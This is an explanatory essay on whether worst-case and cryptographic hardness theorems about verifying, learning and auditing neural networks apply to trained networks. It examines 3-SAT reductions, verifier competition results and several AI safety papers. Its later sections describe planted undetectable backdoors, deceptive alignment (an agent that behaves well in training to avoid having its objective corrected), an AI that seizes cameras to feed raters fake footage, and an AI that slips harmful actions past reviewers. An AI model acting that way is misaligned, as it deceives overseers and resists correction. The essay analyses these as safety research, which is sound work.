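# Do worst-case complexity and cryptographic hardness results apply to typical trained neural networks?

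## What a hardness theorem says, and about which networks

A hardness theorem about neural networks is a proof that some task involving a network has no fast algorithm, usually assuming a widely believed but unproved conjecture. The task may be to check that a network never gives a forbidden output, to learn a network's behaviour from examples, or to detect whether someone has hidden a behaviour in it. A developer or auditor would like to do all of these before relying on a model, so the theorems look like bad news for AI safety.

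How much the hardness theorems matter depends on whether they apply to the networks that people actually train, and researchers disagree about that. Many of the proofs construct an unusual network by hand, or assume an adversary who builds one, and critics reply that ordinary training never produces such networks. Others argue that a safety guarantee has to cover them anyway, because a model may be misaligned (it may pursue something other than what its developers intended) or somebody may have tampered with its training. Other researchers study what is hard for most networks drawn from a specified probability distribution. Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "worst case", which can refer to the network, the input, the data or the person who did the training.

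### Networks, weights and verification

A neural network is a function computed in layers. Each node in a layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. Most of the proofs discussed here use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), σ(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The network's weights are the multipliers in the sums and the added constants. The layout and the weights together determine the function the network computes.

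Training sets a network's weights, usually by gradient descent. A program starts from random weights, measures the network's error on some data, works out which small change to each weight would reduce that error, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. It repeats this many times, and the final weights make a trained network. No programmer chose the individual weights, and in general nobody can tell from them how the network will behave on an input nobody has tried.

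In neural network verification, a verifier receives a network, a range of allowed inputs and a description of some output, and must decide whether any allowed input produces that output. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One question was whether a network could ever advise "clear of conflict" while another aircraft was close by and on a collision course. Sampling inputs might find such a case but could not prove that none exists.

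### Reductions and NP-hardness

An algorithm is efficient if its running time is at most some polynomial in the size n of its input, such as n². An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps is not efficient.

The standard example of a problem with no known efficient algorithm is 3-SAT. An instance is a logical formula made of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with "or", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. An algorithm can check a proposed choice quickly, but finding one that works may take very long. Problems whose solutions an efficient algorithm can check form the class NP. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient algorithms for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. Most complexity theorists believe that no efficient algorithm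 for it exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved this.

To show that a new problem is NP-hard, one writes a reduction, which is an efficient procedure that turns any 3-SAT formula into an instance of the new problem with the same yes-or-no answer. Anyone with a fast method for the new problem could then solve 3-SAT quickly by translating the formula first.

The results here concern worst-case hardness, which means that no efficient algorithm solves every instance. Most instances may still be easy. *NP-hard problems aren't always hard* points out that a huge proportion of randomly generated satisfiability problems are easy, and that AI researchers often translate their problems into satisfiability because fast off-the-shelf solvers exist.

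### A formula turned into a network

The blog post *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* contains a reduction small enough to work by hand. It starts from a formula with four variables and four clauses, where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

(x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₃ ∨ x₄) ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₄)

The network will have one input per variable, with +1 standing for true and −1 for false. But inputs to a network are real numbers, and nothing so far stops somebody from feeding in 0.3. The first gadget deals with this:

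p(x) = σ(x) + σ(−x) − 2σ(x − 1) − 2σ(−x − 1)

Between −1 and 1, the last two terms vanish and p(x) is the distance of x from zero. Outside that range, the penalty from those terms grows twice as fast as the distance, so p falls. So p reaches its maximum value, 1, only at x = −1 and x = 1.

Then comes one ReLU per clause. For the clause (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) the term is

−σ(−x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 2)

The clause fails only when x₁ and x₂ are −1 and x₃ is +1. The sum inside the ReLU is then 3 − 2 = 1, and the term subtracts 1 from the output. If any part of the clause is true, the sum is −1 or less and the ReLU returns 0.

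The network outputs p(x₁) + p(x₂) + p(x₃) + p(x₄) minus the four clause penalties. Each p is at most 1 and no penalty is negative, so the output never exceeds 4. It equals 4 only if every input is exactly at a peak and no clause fails. So the network can reach the threshold 4 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

Take x₁ and x₂ true, x₃ false and x₄ true, which satisfies the formula. Then change x₄ to false, which breaks the second clause.

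| Sum inside the clause's ReLU | x = (1, 1, −1, 1) | x = (1, 1, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| −x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 2 | −5 | −5 |
| x₁ − x₃ − x₄ − 2 | −1 | 1 |
| −x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2 | −3 | −5 |
| −x₁ + x₂ − x₄ − 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Network output | 4 | 3 |

Hedging does not help: with x₄ at 0.5 all the penalties are zero, but p(x₄) is only 0.5 and the output is 3.5.

This network has 20 ReLUs, four for each variable and one for each clause. A formula with n variables and m clauses needs 4n + m ReLUs and a threshold of n, so the translation is quick. An efficient method for deciding whether a network with one hidden layer can reach a threshold would therefore solve 3-SAT efficiently. The post also calls the problem exponentially hard, which does not follow. NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm (if P ≠ NP), but not one whose running time falls between polynomial and exponential. In October 2026,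 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, showing that 3-SAT itself has such an algorithm (Aaronson, 2026).

The first published proof that network verification is NP-complete is in an appendix to the paper on Reluplex, the verification program that Katz and colleagues built. They translated 3-SAT formulas into networks, using gadgets for "or", "not" and "and", plus one meant to force every input close to 0 or 1. That last gadget did not work, because with its tolerance set to 0.1 it accepts an input of 0.5. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and fixed the error, and supplied a missing step in the argument that the problem is in NP. They also strengthened the theorem by proving that a single hidden layer and a single output are enough for NP-hardness.

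Their repair also shows why the problem is hard. Once we know whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative, the problem becomes a linear program, a system of linear inequalities that an efficient algorithm can solve. The hard part is finding the right pattern of signs, because k ReLUs allow 2ᵏ patterns. The collision-avoidance networks had 300 ReLUs each, so there were 2³⁰⁰ patterns, far too many to check one by one. Katz and colleagues still proved several safety properties of these networks, because many of the ReLUs turned out not to matter during the search. The paper's NP-completeness proof is therefore compatible with its verifier working on these trained networks.

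A verifier that certifies safety must answer the opposite question, whether every allowed input gives an acceptable output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes that this version is complete for coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers are easy to check. For practical purposes, it is just as hard as the original question.

### The weights spell out the formula

The formula can be read from the last four hidden nodes of the worked example. The pattern of +1, −1 and 0 on each node shows which variables occur in the clause and which of them are negated. Someone put the formula there, so it is fair to ask whether gradient descent, run on photographs or text, would ever arrive at weights like these.

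Sälzer and Lange addressed a version of this worry, conceding that real applications may seldom contain the combination of values in their basic construction (−1, 0, ½ and 1). They therefore proved that verification stays NP-hard when the only available weights are zero, one negative number and one positive number, whatever those two numbers are. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that hardness also persists when each hidden node has only a constant number of non-zero weights, all of modest size.

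These results fully answer an objection about the values of the weights. They do much less to address how those values are arranged, because in each proof someone still arranges them to encode a hard problem. *Parameterized Hardness* acknowledges this and leaves open which further assumptions would be natural and whether networks trained on real-world data satisfy them.

### Hard on most instances

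A problem is average-case hard if no efficient algorithm succeeds on most instances drawn from a stated probability distribution. The same problem can be hard under one distribution and easy under another.

A cryptographic assumption is the unproved belief that a particular problem is hard for randomly drawn instances. Encryption and digital signatures rely on such assumptions because a code that is hard to break for only a few keys would leave most users unprotected.

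The basic object in cryptography is the one-way function, a function f that is easy to compute but hard to invert: given f(x) for a random x, no efficient algorithm can find any input that f maps to the same value. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate, because the product is quick to compute and nobody knows a fast way to factor it on an ordinary computer. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, explain that no cryptographic task is possible unless one-way functions exist, and that whether P ≠ NP would guarantee their existence is a long-standing open question. NP-hardness is therefore no substitute for one-wayness. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, observed that an NP-complete problem can be quickly solvable on most instances that arise in practice, and that a cryptographer needs a way to generate instances that are nearly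 all hard.

If a theorem about networks rests on a cryptographic assumption, it involves some randomness. But that randomness may be in a secret key that somebody built into the network, in which case the theorem does not automatically apply to networks produced by honest training.

### Who picks the worst case

In *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis*, Roughgarden (2019) compares worst-case analysis to Murphy's Law, since it assumes that any algorithm will receive the input it handles worst. He finds this "rather paranoid" outside cryptography. His best-known example is the simplex method, which routinely solves linear programs with millions of variables, although Klee and Minty showed in 1972 that it takes exponential time on some contrived programs.

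Proofs often express the same idea with an "adversary", which is usually shorthand for "for all" rather than a real person. The theorem's meaning depends on which objects the "for all" covers.

Verification involves two worst cases that are easy to confuse. Verifying a network means checking whether even one allowed input gives the bad output, so the first worst case is over inputs. The second is over networks, because the hardness theorem shows that no efficient method can do this check correctly for all of them. Someone may want a guarantee over every input for one particular trained network, and the theorem leaves open whether that network is among the hard ones.

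When the task is training, the "for all" ranges over data sets. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) summarises a result by Blum and Rivest, who proved that training is NP-complete even for a network with just two hidden nodes. The network's layout is fixed and nobody has planted any weights. The difficulty comes from a data set built to be hard, which a large collection of photographs need not resemble.

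In learning theory, a learner sees inputs together with an unknown network's outputs and must predict further outputs. The usual standard requires success for every network and every distribution of inputs, so an adversary can choose both. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (Daniely and Vardi, 2020) shows, under an assumption about random logical formulas, that learning is still hard when the weights are random, for instance drawn from a normal distribution. The adversary can still tailor the input distribution to those weights, so "most networks are hard to learn" is an incomplete summary of the result.

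Someone can also build a worst-case network on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on special inputs and leaves ordinary behaviour unchanged. Anyone with the secret key can change a few insignificant digits in an application and have it approved. The bank will not detect the backdoor by measuring accuracy on its own test data. For two simple families of network, the paper proves under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the weights. In these cases, the firm uses the prescribed data and training algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. Even if honest training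 would not produce such a network, the bank has no efficient way to tell which kind it has received.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, divide the choices differently. Their attacker picks the distribution of inputs and the original function. The trigger, the input that activates the backdoor, is then drawn at random, and the attacker supplies a second function that differs from the original on the trigger and almost nowhere else. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which. If the attacker could also choose the trigger, hiding the backdoor would be too easy. With a random trigger, an efficient defence exists for some classes of function.

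Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a model behaves well in training in order to act differently later. It fits none of these descriptions neatly. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems (2019)* illustrates it with an agent on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but it has learned the objective of reaching corner B. Only the first two of five episodes are training, and a visit to B during training would lead to a correction that replaces the agent's objective with A. An agent that goes to B immediately therefore reaches it only once, while an agent that goes to A in both training episodes and to B afterward reaches B three times.

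A deceptively aligned model looks backdoored from the outside, with the end of training as its trigger, but its weights and trigger came from gradient descent on the developer's own data rather than from an attacker. *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* points out that any backdoor someone inserts by further training could also have arisen by coincidence in an ordinary training run, so the two differ only in intention. The reduction from 3-SAT cannot establish how closely gradient descent on the developer's data resembles an adversary.

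## The case that training does not produce worst cases

Critics of the hardness theorems think gradient descent does not resemble an adversary, because nothing in it steers the weights towards encoding a difficult logical formula. Past experience also supports them. Theorists proved decades ago that training neural networks is intractable in the worst case, and engineers trained them anyway. Since those theorems were a poor guide to practice, the critics see little reason to expect more from theorems about verifying or interpreting networks.

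### Training was supposed to be intractable

In 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden nodes can reproduce every label in a list of examples. People who train networks rarely face that question, because they can tolerate a few errors and add hidden nodes. With enough hidden nodes, some choice of weights fits any finite list of examples, provided no input appears with two different labels.

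A 2006 theorem by Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov is harder to avoid. Extra hidden nodes do not help, because the theorem already allows the learner to return any predictor. The theorem concerns intersections of half-spaces. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and a point is in the intersection if it lies on the right side of every boundary. A network with one hidden layer can test this with one ReLU per boundary. Each ReLU outputs zero on the right side and a positive number on the wrong side, so the sum is zero only for points in the intersection. Daniely and Vardi recount that learning such functions from examples is hard if the shortest vector problem is hard and the number of half-spaces grows as a fixed power of the number of inputs. The shortest vector problem is to find the shortest step between two points of a regular grid in many dimensions, and some encryption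 schemes rely on its difficulty.

Under Daniely and Vardi's version of the usual standard, a learner must run in polynomial time and, with probability at least 9/10, return a predictor whose average squared error is at most 1/10. A learner fails if it misses this standard for even one combination of target function and input distribution.

Klivans and Sherstov took their bad combinations from cryptography, using a target function that decrypts messages. In a public-key system, anyone can encrypt bits and so produce unlimited examples, each pairing a ciphertext with the bit it encrypts. A learner that could use these examples to predict the bit in a new ciphertext would break the encryption.

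The success of gradient descent is compatible with all of this. The theorem implies that gradient descent will fail on encrypted bits if the encryption is secure, and training on photographs does not test that. In *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis*, Roughgarden suggests that gradient descent probably succeeds because of special properties of real data and of the training algorithms. Even if real weights look random instead of contrived, that alone would not explain the success, because Daniely and Vardi's hardness result applies to random weights.

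The critics are right about the history, but it supports their argument only because we can explain what was unusual about the hard cases. We would like a similar explanation for verification.

### What verifiers manage in practice

Verification allows a more direct test, because the tools run on networks that people have trained. An annual competition compares them on standard hardware. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tool decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the desired property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Many problems had a time limit of under two minutes.

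The leading tools can succeed even though the problem is NP-hard, because they split it into cases only where needed. They first compute the range of values each ReLU's input can take as the network's input varies over the allowed set. If that range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the ReLU is stable. It behaves like a linear function, so the tool doesn't need to split on it. The tool then picks an unstable ReLU, splits the problem into a positive and a negative case, recomputes the ranges, and repeats until it has proved every case safe or found a violation. The number of cases can double with each split, but the tool needs few splits if most ReLUs are stable or if the ranges settle the question early.

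The benchmarks vary a great deal in size:

| Benchmark | Network parameters | Inputs | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 |
| Networks built from 3-SAT formulas | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 100 |

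The overall figure of 94% needs careful interpretation. Nearly a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The largest network accounts for only 18 problems, and some of those involve changing a single pixel. Developers also trained several of the networks with methods intended to make verification easier. This partly supports the critics, since it suggests that training can help a network avoid the hard cases, but it also means that the results are not a sample of what ordinary training produces.

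The networks in the table's last row are worst-case constructions of the kind the theorems use. The competition uses them to catch bugs in verifiers, since the answers are known in advance. The formulas have at most 100 variables, which is small for modern 3-SAT solvers, so these tests give little evidence of how verifiers would perform on a large formula.

Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites an existing network so that it computes exactly the same function but has fewer stable ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to verify. The difficulty of verification therefore depends on how the weights are arranged as well as on what the network does. A trained network may be easy to verify because of an arrangement that someone could undo without changing the network's behaviour.

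These results are for networks much smaller than language models, and for much more limited questions. Large open-weight language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, over a million times as many as the vision transformers in the competition, which their designers deliberately made shallow and narrow. A typical question is whether an image keeps its label when every pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range.

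The benchmark closest to language includes a classifier that detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only the small classifier that reads the list. It proves that the classifier gives the right answer throughout a box containing the lists for several rephrasings of a sentence. A new rephrasing may fall outside the box. For a question such as "does this model ever deceive its user?", nobody knows how to write the forbidden outputs as inequalities.

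### When worst-case analysis gives bad advice

In *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis*, Roughgarden argues more generally that worst-case analysis is too crude to give useful guidance on some problems, including neural network training, linear programming and clustering.

Linear programming is the clearest example of the gap between worst-case and practical performance. The ellipsoid method runs in polynomial time on every linear program and the simplex method does not, yet the simplex method is much faster in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this discrepancy with smoothed analysis, in which an adversary chooses any linear program and a small random error, with standard deviation σ, is then added to each of its numbers. They proved that the expected running time of a version of the simplex method is polynomial in the size of the program and in 1/σ, so even the hardest programs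 become tractable on average after a little noise is added.

Almost every standard formulation of clustering, the task of sorting data points into natural groups, is NP-hard, yet simple algorithms regularly find sensible groups. Their success has a different explanation, based on the stability of the best grouping. If that grouping stays the same however we stretch the distances, each by its own factor between 1 and 2, efficient algorithms can find it under several common definitions of "best", including k-means. Data without this stability may have no meaningful groups, in which case the difficulty of finding the best grouping matters little.

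These are good arguments. In both examples, someone identified a property that realistic inputs plausibly have and proved that the problem becomes easy when they have it. The objection about neural networks does not yet meet that standard. Roughgarden offers no such property for trained networks, and he says that explaining their success is an urgent problem for the field. Until someone names the property, the claim that trained networks are not worst cases is only a reasonable guess about what the explanation will look like.

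Whether AI safety deserves the exemption that Roughgarden grants to cryptography is a large part of the dispute.

### Impossible goals and achievable ones

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who wrote his doctoral thesis on worst-case assumptions, expects most such assumptions to make a machine learning problem impossible, not just slow to solve. The usual reason is the no-free-lunch theorem. All learners do equally well on unseen inputs when results are averaged over every possible way of labelling the inputs, so a learner that assumes nothing about the world cannot beat guessing. Steinhardt also notes that "the worst case" can mean different assumptions, depending on which part of the environment is treated as adversarial. He is more optimistic that assumptions grounded in experiments will continue to hold for much more capable systems.

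Whether a learner can succeed against an adversary depends on the goal. Suppose an adversary chooses a sequence of bits and we must predict each one before seeing it. No method can guarantee being right more than half the time. But if 100 advisers also make predictions, we can aim to do nearly as well as the best adviser in hindsight. Our regret is the number of mistakes we make beyond that adviser's. A standard method gives each adviser a weight, lowers it each time that adviser is wrong, and chooses whom to follow at random in proportion to the weights. For N advisers and T rounds, its expected regret is at most √((T/2) ln N), whatever the adversary does. With 100 advisers and 10,000 rounds, we expect at most about 152 extra mistakes, or 1.5% of all predictions.

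A safety requirement may be more like the second goal than the first. A model can avoid deliberately hurting people without answering every question correctly. Steinhardt's objection is strong against demanding that a model perform well everywhere, but much weaker against demanding that it never do one particular kind of thing. It is still unknown whether a model can meet the narrower demand in the worst case.

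### Three papers that argue from the worst case

Several recent papers draw conclusions about AI safety from worst-case theorems, and they are a good test of the critics' objection.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the most sweeping claim, that five separate proofs rule out AI that is both safe and highly capable. The computational proof turns a logical formula into a policy, a rule that maps inputs to actions, which acts safely only on inputs that make the formula true. The policy is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is always true, so verifying safety is coNP-complete. The theorem covers every policy that a sufficiently flexible architecture could express, but it does not show that verification is hard for the policies training would select.

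Yao adds that the problem remains hard if we tolerate a small error rate, which would matter more in practice. The proof covers error rates below 2⁻ᵐ, the rate produced by a single bad input among 2ᵐ. Yao says that high-stakes systems need an error rate of about one in a billion, and that for complex systems this falls well inside the intractable range. But one in a billion is below 2⁻ᵐ only when m is 29 or less, and a computer can try all of the inputs in that case, since there are at most about 540 million. For larger m the proof does not apply, and random testing becomes an option. Three billion trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, as long as the trials resemble the inputs the system will meet.

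Another of the five theorems states that robustly safe ReLU networks have measure zero, meaning that they occupy no volume in the space of possible weights, so training would almost never find one. The theorem is false. A counterexample is a single ReLU, σ(wx + b), with x between 0 and 1 and positive outputs counted as safe. Whenever w is between −0.1 and 0.1 and b is between 0.9 and 1.1, the output is at least 0.8, and these weights fill a square with positive area. The proof wrongly assumes that an arbitrarily small change in the weights can eliminate a safety margin of any size. Yao's own simulation of 50,000 random linear policies found that a small but nonzero share, 0.372%, met its safety threshold.

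Yao anticipates the objection about worst cases and replies that a capable, misaligned system would look for the situations in which its safeguards fail. That is a reason to worry about the worst input, but it does not show that training produces the worst network.

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) makes the narrower claim that no verifier can be sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), complete (it never rejects an aligned one) and tractable (it runs in polynomial time) all at once. The first of the paper's two theorems relies on the NP-hardness of network verification. For architectures that can run any computer program, the theorem uses a stronger result, Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide whether a system is aligned. Agarwal accepts that deployed language models, with their limited context and finite precision, fall only under the NP-hardness result.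 That result requires the verifier to be right about every network in the class, including networks that encode 3-SAT formulas, so the critics' objection applies in full.

The other theorem is supposed to hold even if P = NP. Agarwal argues that a fast verifier can query only finitely many inputs, and that an aligned and a misaligned system might differ only on the inputs it missed. The example is a classifier that outputs 1 when a number x between 0 and 1 exceeds a threshold θ, and that counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 behave identically except between those two values, so queries can distinguish them only if one falls in that gap. But Agarwal defines a verifier as something that receives the system itself, so it could read θ and compare it with 0.05, which is sound, complete and extremely fast. The theorem therefore limits only auditors who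 test the system without access to its weights.

Agarwal also trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden ReLUs to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. A method called interval bound propagation, which passes a range of possible values through each layer, certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region and was inconclusive on larger ones. Agarwal takes this to confirm the theory. A simpler explanation is that interval bounds are loose. The 32 ReLUs divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each, so a computer could check the whole region exactly in moments by finding the lowest value on every piece.

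The third paper is more careful and closer to what interpretability researchers do. They often look for a circuit, a small set of neurons that accounts for some behaviour of the network. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, formalised many versions of this search. One is to decide whether a given network has a circuit, within a given size limit, that reproduces the network's output on a given input. This problem is NP-complete, and limiting the network's depth does not make it tractable. If the circuit must agree with the network on every input, the problem belongs to a class that theorists believe is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means considering all inputs.

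A modest change makes the single-input problem easy. Instead of the smallest circuit that reproduces the output, we look for any circuit that does, along with one neuron whose removal from it would change the output. If deleting every neuron would change the output, we can delete them one at a time until it first changes. The circuit we had just before the last deletion is a solution, and the last neuron deleted is the one whose removal changes the output. This is a weaker kind of explanation, because the circuit may still contain many useless neurons. Adolfi and colleagues think a popular automated method for finding circuits in effect solves this easier problem, which would explain why its results are often useful but seldom minimal.

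Their hardness theorems cover all multilayer perceptrons, the plain layered networks described earlier, so they do not show that the problems are hard on trained networks either. The paper acknowledges this, and defends worst-case analysis as a way to learn which problems are solvable without extra assumptions. It allows that trained networks might have a helpful internal structure, but says the available evidence is against it, since existing methods often disagree with each other or find circuits that fail to match the network. That evidence is weak, because the methods could give poor results as easily from their own flaws, or because the behaviour has no small circuit, as from the problem being hard on trained networks.

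### What past success does not establish

The critics are right that none of the three papers shows that a trained network is hard to verify or interpret. But they often also claim that trained networks are easy to verify or interpret, which requires separate evidence.

The success of training provides little evidence that it does not produce worst cases. We judge an image classifier by its average error on new images, and it can score very well while giving a disastrous output on some rare input. Finding weights that work well on average is a different computational problem from finding out what those weights do on every input, and a fast method for the first does not solve the second. The record of success is also selective, since it consists of the tasks on which training worked. Gradient descent fails to learn some functions, and those failures usually don't lead to a product that people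 would notice.

The success of verifiers is better evidence, but it is mixed. The competition's organisers describe six image classifiers that researchers had trained so that their robustness could be proved. The leading verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 questions about each classifier, and it failed to finish on 5% of them overall. It timed out on 6.6% of the questions about one network and 14.3% of those about a wider network for the same task. On a version of the task with larger changes to the images, the rate was 1.3% for both widths. A faster verifier might answer these questions, so the timeouts do not prove that the questions are intrinsically hard. But they show that training can produce networks about which the best current tools fail to answer some questions, even when nobody has hidden a formula in the weights.

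## The case that safety needs worst-case guarantees

Even if most trained networks are easy to check, a developer still has to decide whether to release a particular one. Defenders of worst-case analysis think developers should not rely on a good record on typical networks, because a capable model may itself search for the cases its developers missed. Their other reasons for assuming the worst support weaker conclusions.

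### Reasons for assuming the worst

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks that people in his field often conflate these reasons. The strongest applies when something is optimising against you. In his example, ten smart people check an unaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden traps, and the AI probably comes up with a harmful action that they miss. The rarity of such actions doesn't protect the reviewers. If one plan in a billion is disastrous but looks innocent, picking plans at random will almost never produce one, but a system that searches for such a plan may well find it.

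Another argument is that most of the models training could produce are bad. *Risks from Learned Optimization* suggests that training has more ways to reach a deceptively aligned model than a robustly aligned one, meaning one that keeps to the intended objective outside training. Shlegeris points out that this argument involves no opponent. Gradient descent is not searching for a misaligned model, and would find one only because there are so many. If half of the models it might find were aligned, we would have a 50% chance of getting an aligned one, whereas an opponent choosing from the same models would always give us a misaligned one.

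People also assume the worst because they want a method that works in as many cases as possible. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody is listening, because a scheme that is secure under that assumption is also secure in milder cases. Similarly, an alignment method that worked under pessimistic assumptions would also work under milder ones.

A method that works in the worst case also works in easier cases. But a hardness theorem, which shows that no efficient method handles every case, does not rule out efficient methods for the easier ones. If researchers assume the worst case for the sake of generality and then run into a hardness theorem, they have learned only that their goal of covering every case was too ambitious.

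Shlegeris also worries that unlikely failures add up. He doubts a terrorist will infiltrate the team that labels an AI's training data, but suspects there are about a hundred scenarios as plausible as that one. If each had a 1% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If each had a 0.01% chance, the chance of at least one would be only about 1%, so this argument still depends on how likely the failures are.

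Assuming the worst case is justified only when there is an opponent, and then it matters what the opponent controls. A misaligned model can choose its actions, and a person attacking a model can choose its inputs, so a safety guarantee has to cover the worst actions and inputs they could choose. The hardness theorems also take a worst case, but over networks. This matters in the same way only if something chooses the weights to defeat inspection.

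### Looking for a plausible failure

In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano, founder of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes doing alignment research under pessimistic assumptions. He wants to rule out AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction, however the facts about neural networks turn out. He proposes a training method and looks for a plausible, though not necessarily likely, story in which it produces such an AI. If he finds one, he revises or replaces the method.

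One of Christiano's stories concerns an AI that predicts what a set of cameras will show after each possible course of action. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI carries out the plan that scores best. If the AI understands the world better than the raters do, some plans will involve secretly taking control of the cameras and showing fake footage that the raters would like. That footage can look better than any real outcome, so the AI chooses a plan that produces it. Christiano did not know whether or when this would happen, but he kept looking for a better method because the story contradicted nothing he knew about the world.

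Some stories fail this test. Christiano once imagined an AI that predicts events by simulating physics in full detail, then realised this is impossible when the AI's own computer is part of what it must simulate. He gave up that version, but a less extreme one still worried him.

Aiming for the worst case can make research easier, because thinking of one failure is often quicker than working out how a system will typically behave. Researchers can test a method on toy cases, and a method that holds up in the worst case does not depend on guesses about future AI. Christiano put the chance of finding such a method at 25–50%.

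He anticipates the objection that his stories involve unrealistic networks. He replies that capable networks will probably take some steps that resemble the simple reasoning in the stories, such as logical deduction, and that a method that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to work on something messier. This reply is reasonable for alignment methods but less convincing for verification. Verifiers do well on some trained networks partly because many of their ReLUs are stable, and they would presumably fail on a much simpler network that encodes a hard enough formula.

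Christiano's worst case is also narrower than a complexity theorist's, since he discards failure stories that conflict with what we know. By his standard, a network that encodes a 3-SAT formula counts against a verifier only if someone can plausibly explain how training would produce it. The hardness proofs don't explain this. He compares his approach to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually turned them into exact definitions.

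### Training as an adversary

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a deceptively aligned model to a backdoored one. A deceptively aligned model has no attacker behind it, so the paper treats the training process as the adversary in order to apply the mathematics of backdoors.

ARC makes worst-case assumptions because we know too little about which models training favours to say which ones it will avoid. This reasoning does not require training to be adversarial. But an adversary with no restrictions always wins. It can choose two models that agree on nearly every input and use an input on which they differ as the trigger, and then nobody can tell which model is the original. Restricting the adversary avoids this problem, but any restriction may be false of real training. ARC concluded that its defence against randomly drawn triggers probably would not transfer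 to deceptive alignment, because the trigger would depend on the deceptive model's own careful reasoning.

ARC assumes a worst-case adversary, as cryptographers do, to keep its results general. A defence that beat this adversary would be valuable, but a proof that the adversary wins doesn't show what ordinary training does. ARC accepts this about its own impossibility proof, calling it "rather unlikely" that training would produce anything as precise as the proof's cryptographic construction. ARC considers it much more plausible that trained networks are obscure in an informal sense, since researchers still struggle to understand most of them. Informal obscurity could keep us from detecting deception for now, but no theorem rules out better tools that would reveal it.

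### Failures too rare to test for

Scale creates a need for strong guarantees even without an adversary. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in every 10⁸ queries on average. The probability that a million random tests turn up at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

A model with a 10⁻⁸ chance of causing a disaster on each use has a 99% chance of passing the test. If people then use it ten billion times, we should expect about 10¹⁰ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 disasters.

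| Failure rate per query | Chance that a million tests find a failure | Expected failures in ten billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 63% | 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1% | 100 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01% | 1 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0001% | 0.01 |

If a network passes a million random tests, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about three in a million. That rate would still allow about 30,000 failures in ten billion uses. To reduce the chance of even one failure in those uses to about 1%, we would need a failure rate of one in a trillion. Confirming that rate with the same confidence would take about three trillion random tests, all passed.

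These figures justify demanding an extremely low failure rate when each failure is a disaster, but they do not justify demanding correct behaviour on every possible input, because an input that nobody sends does no harm.

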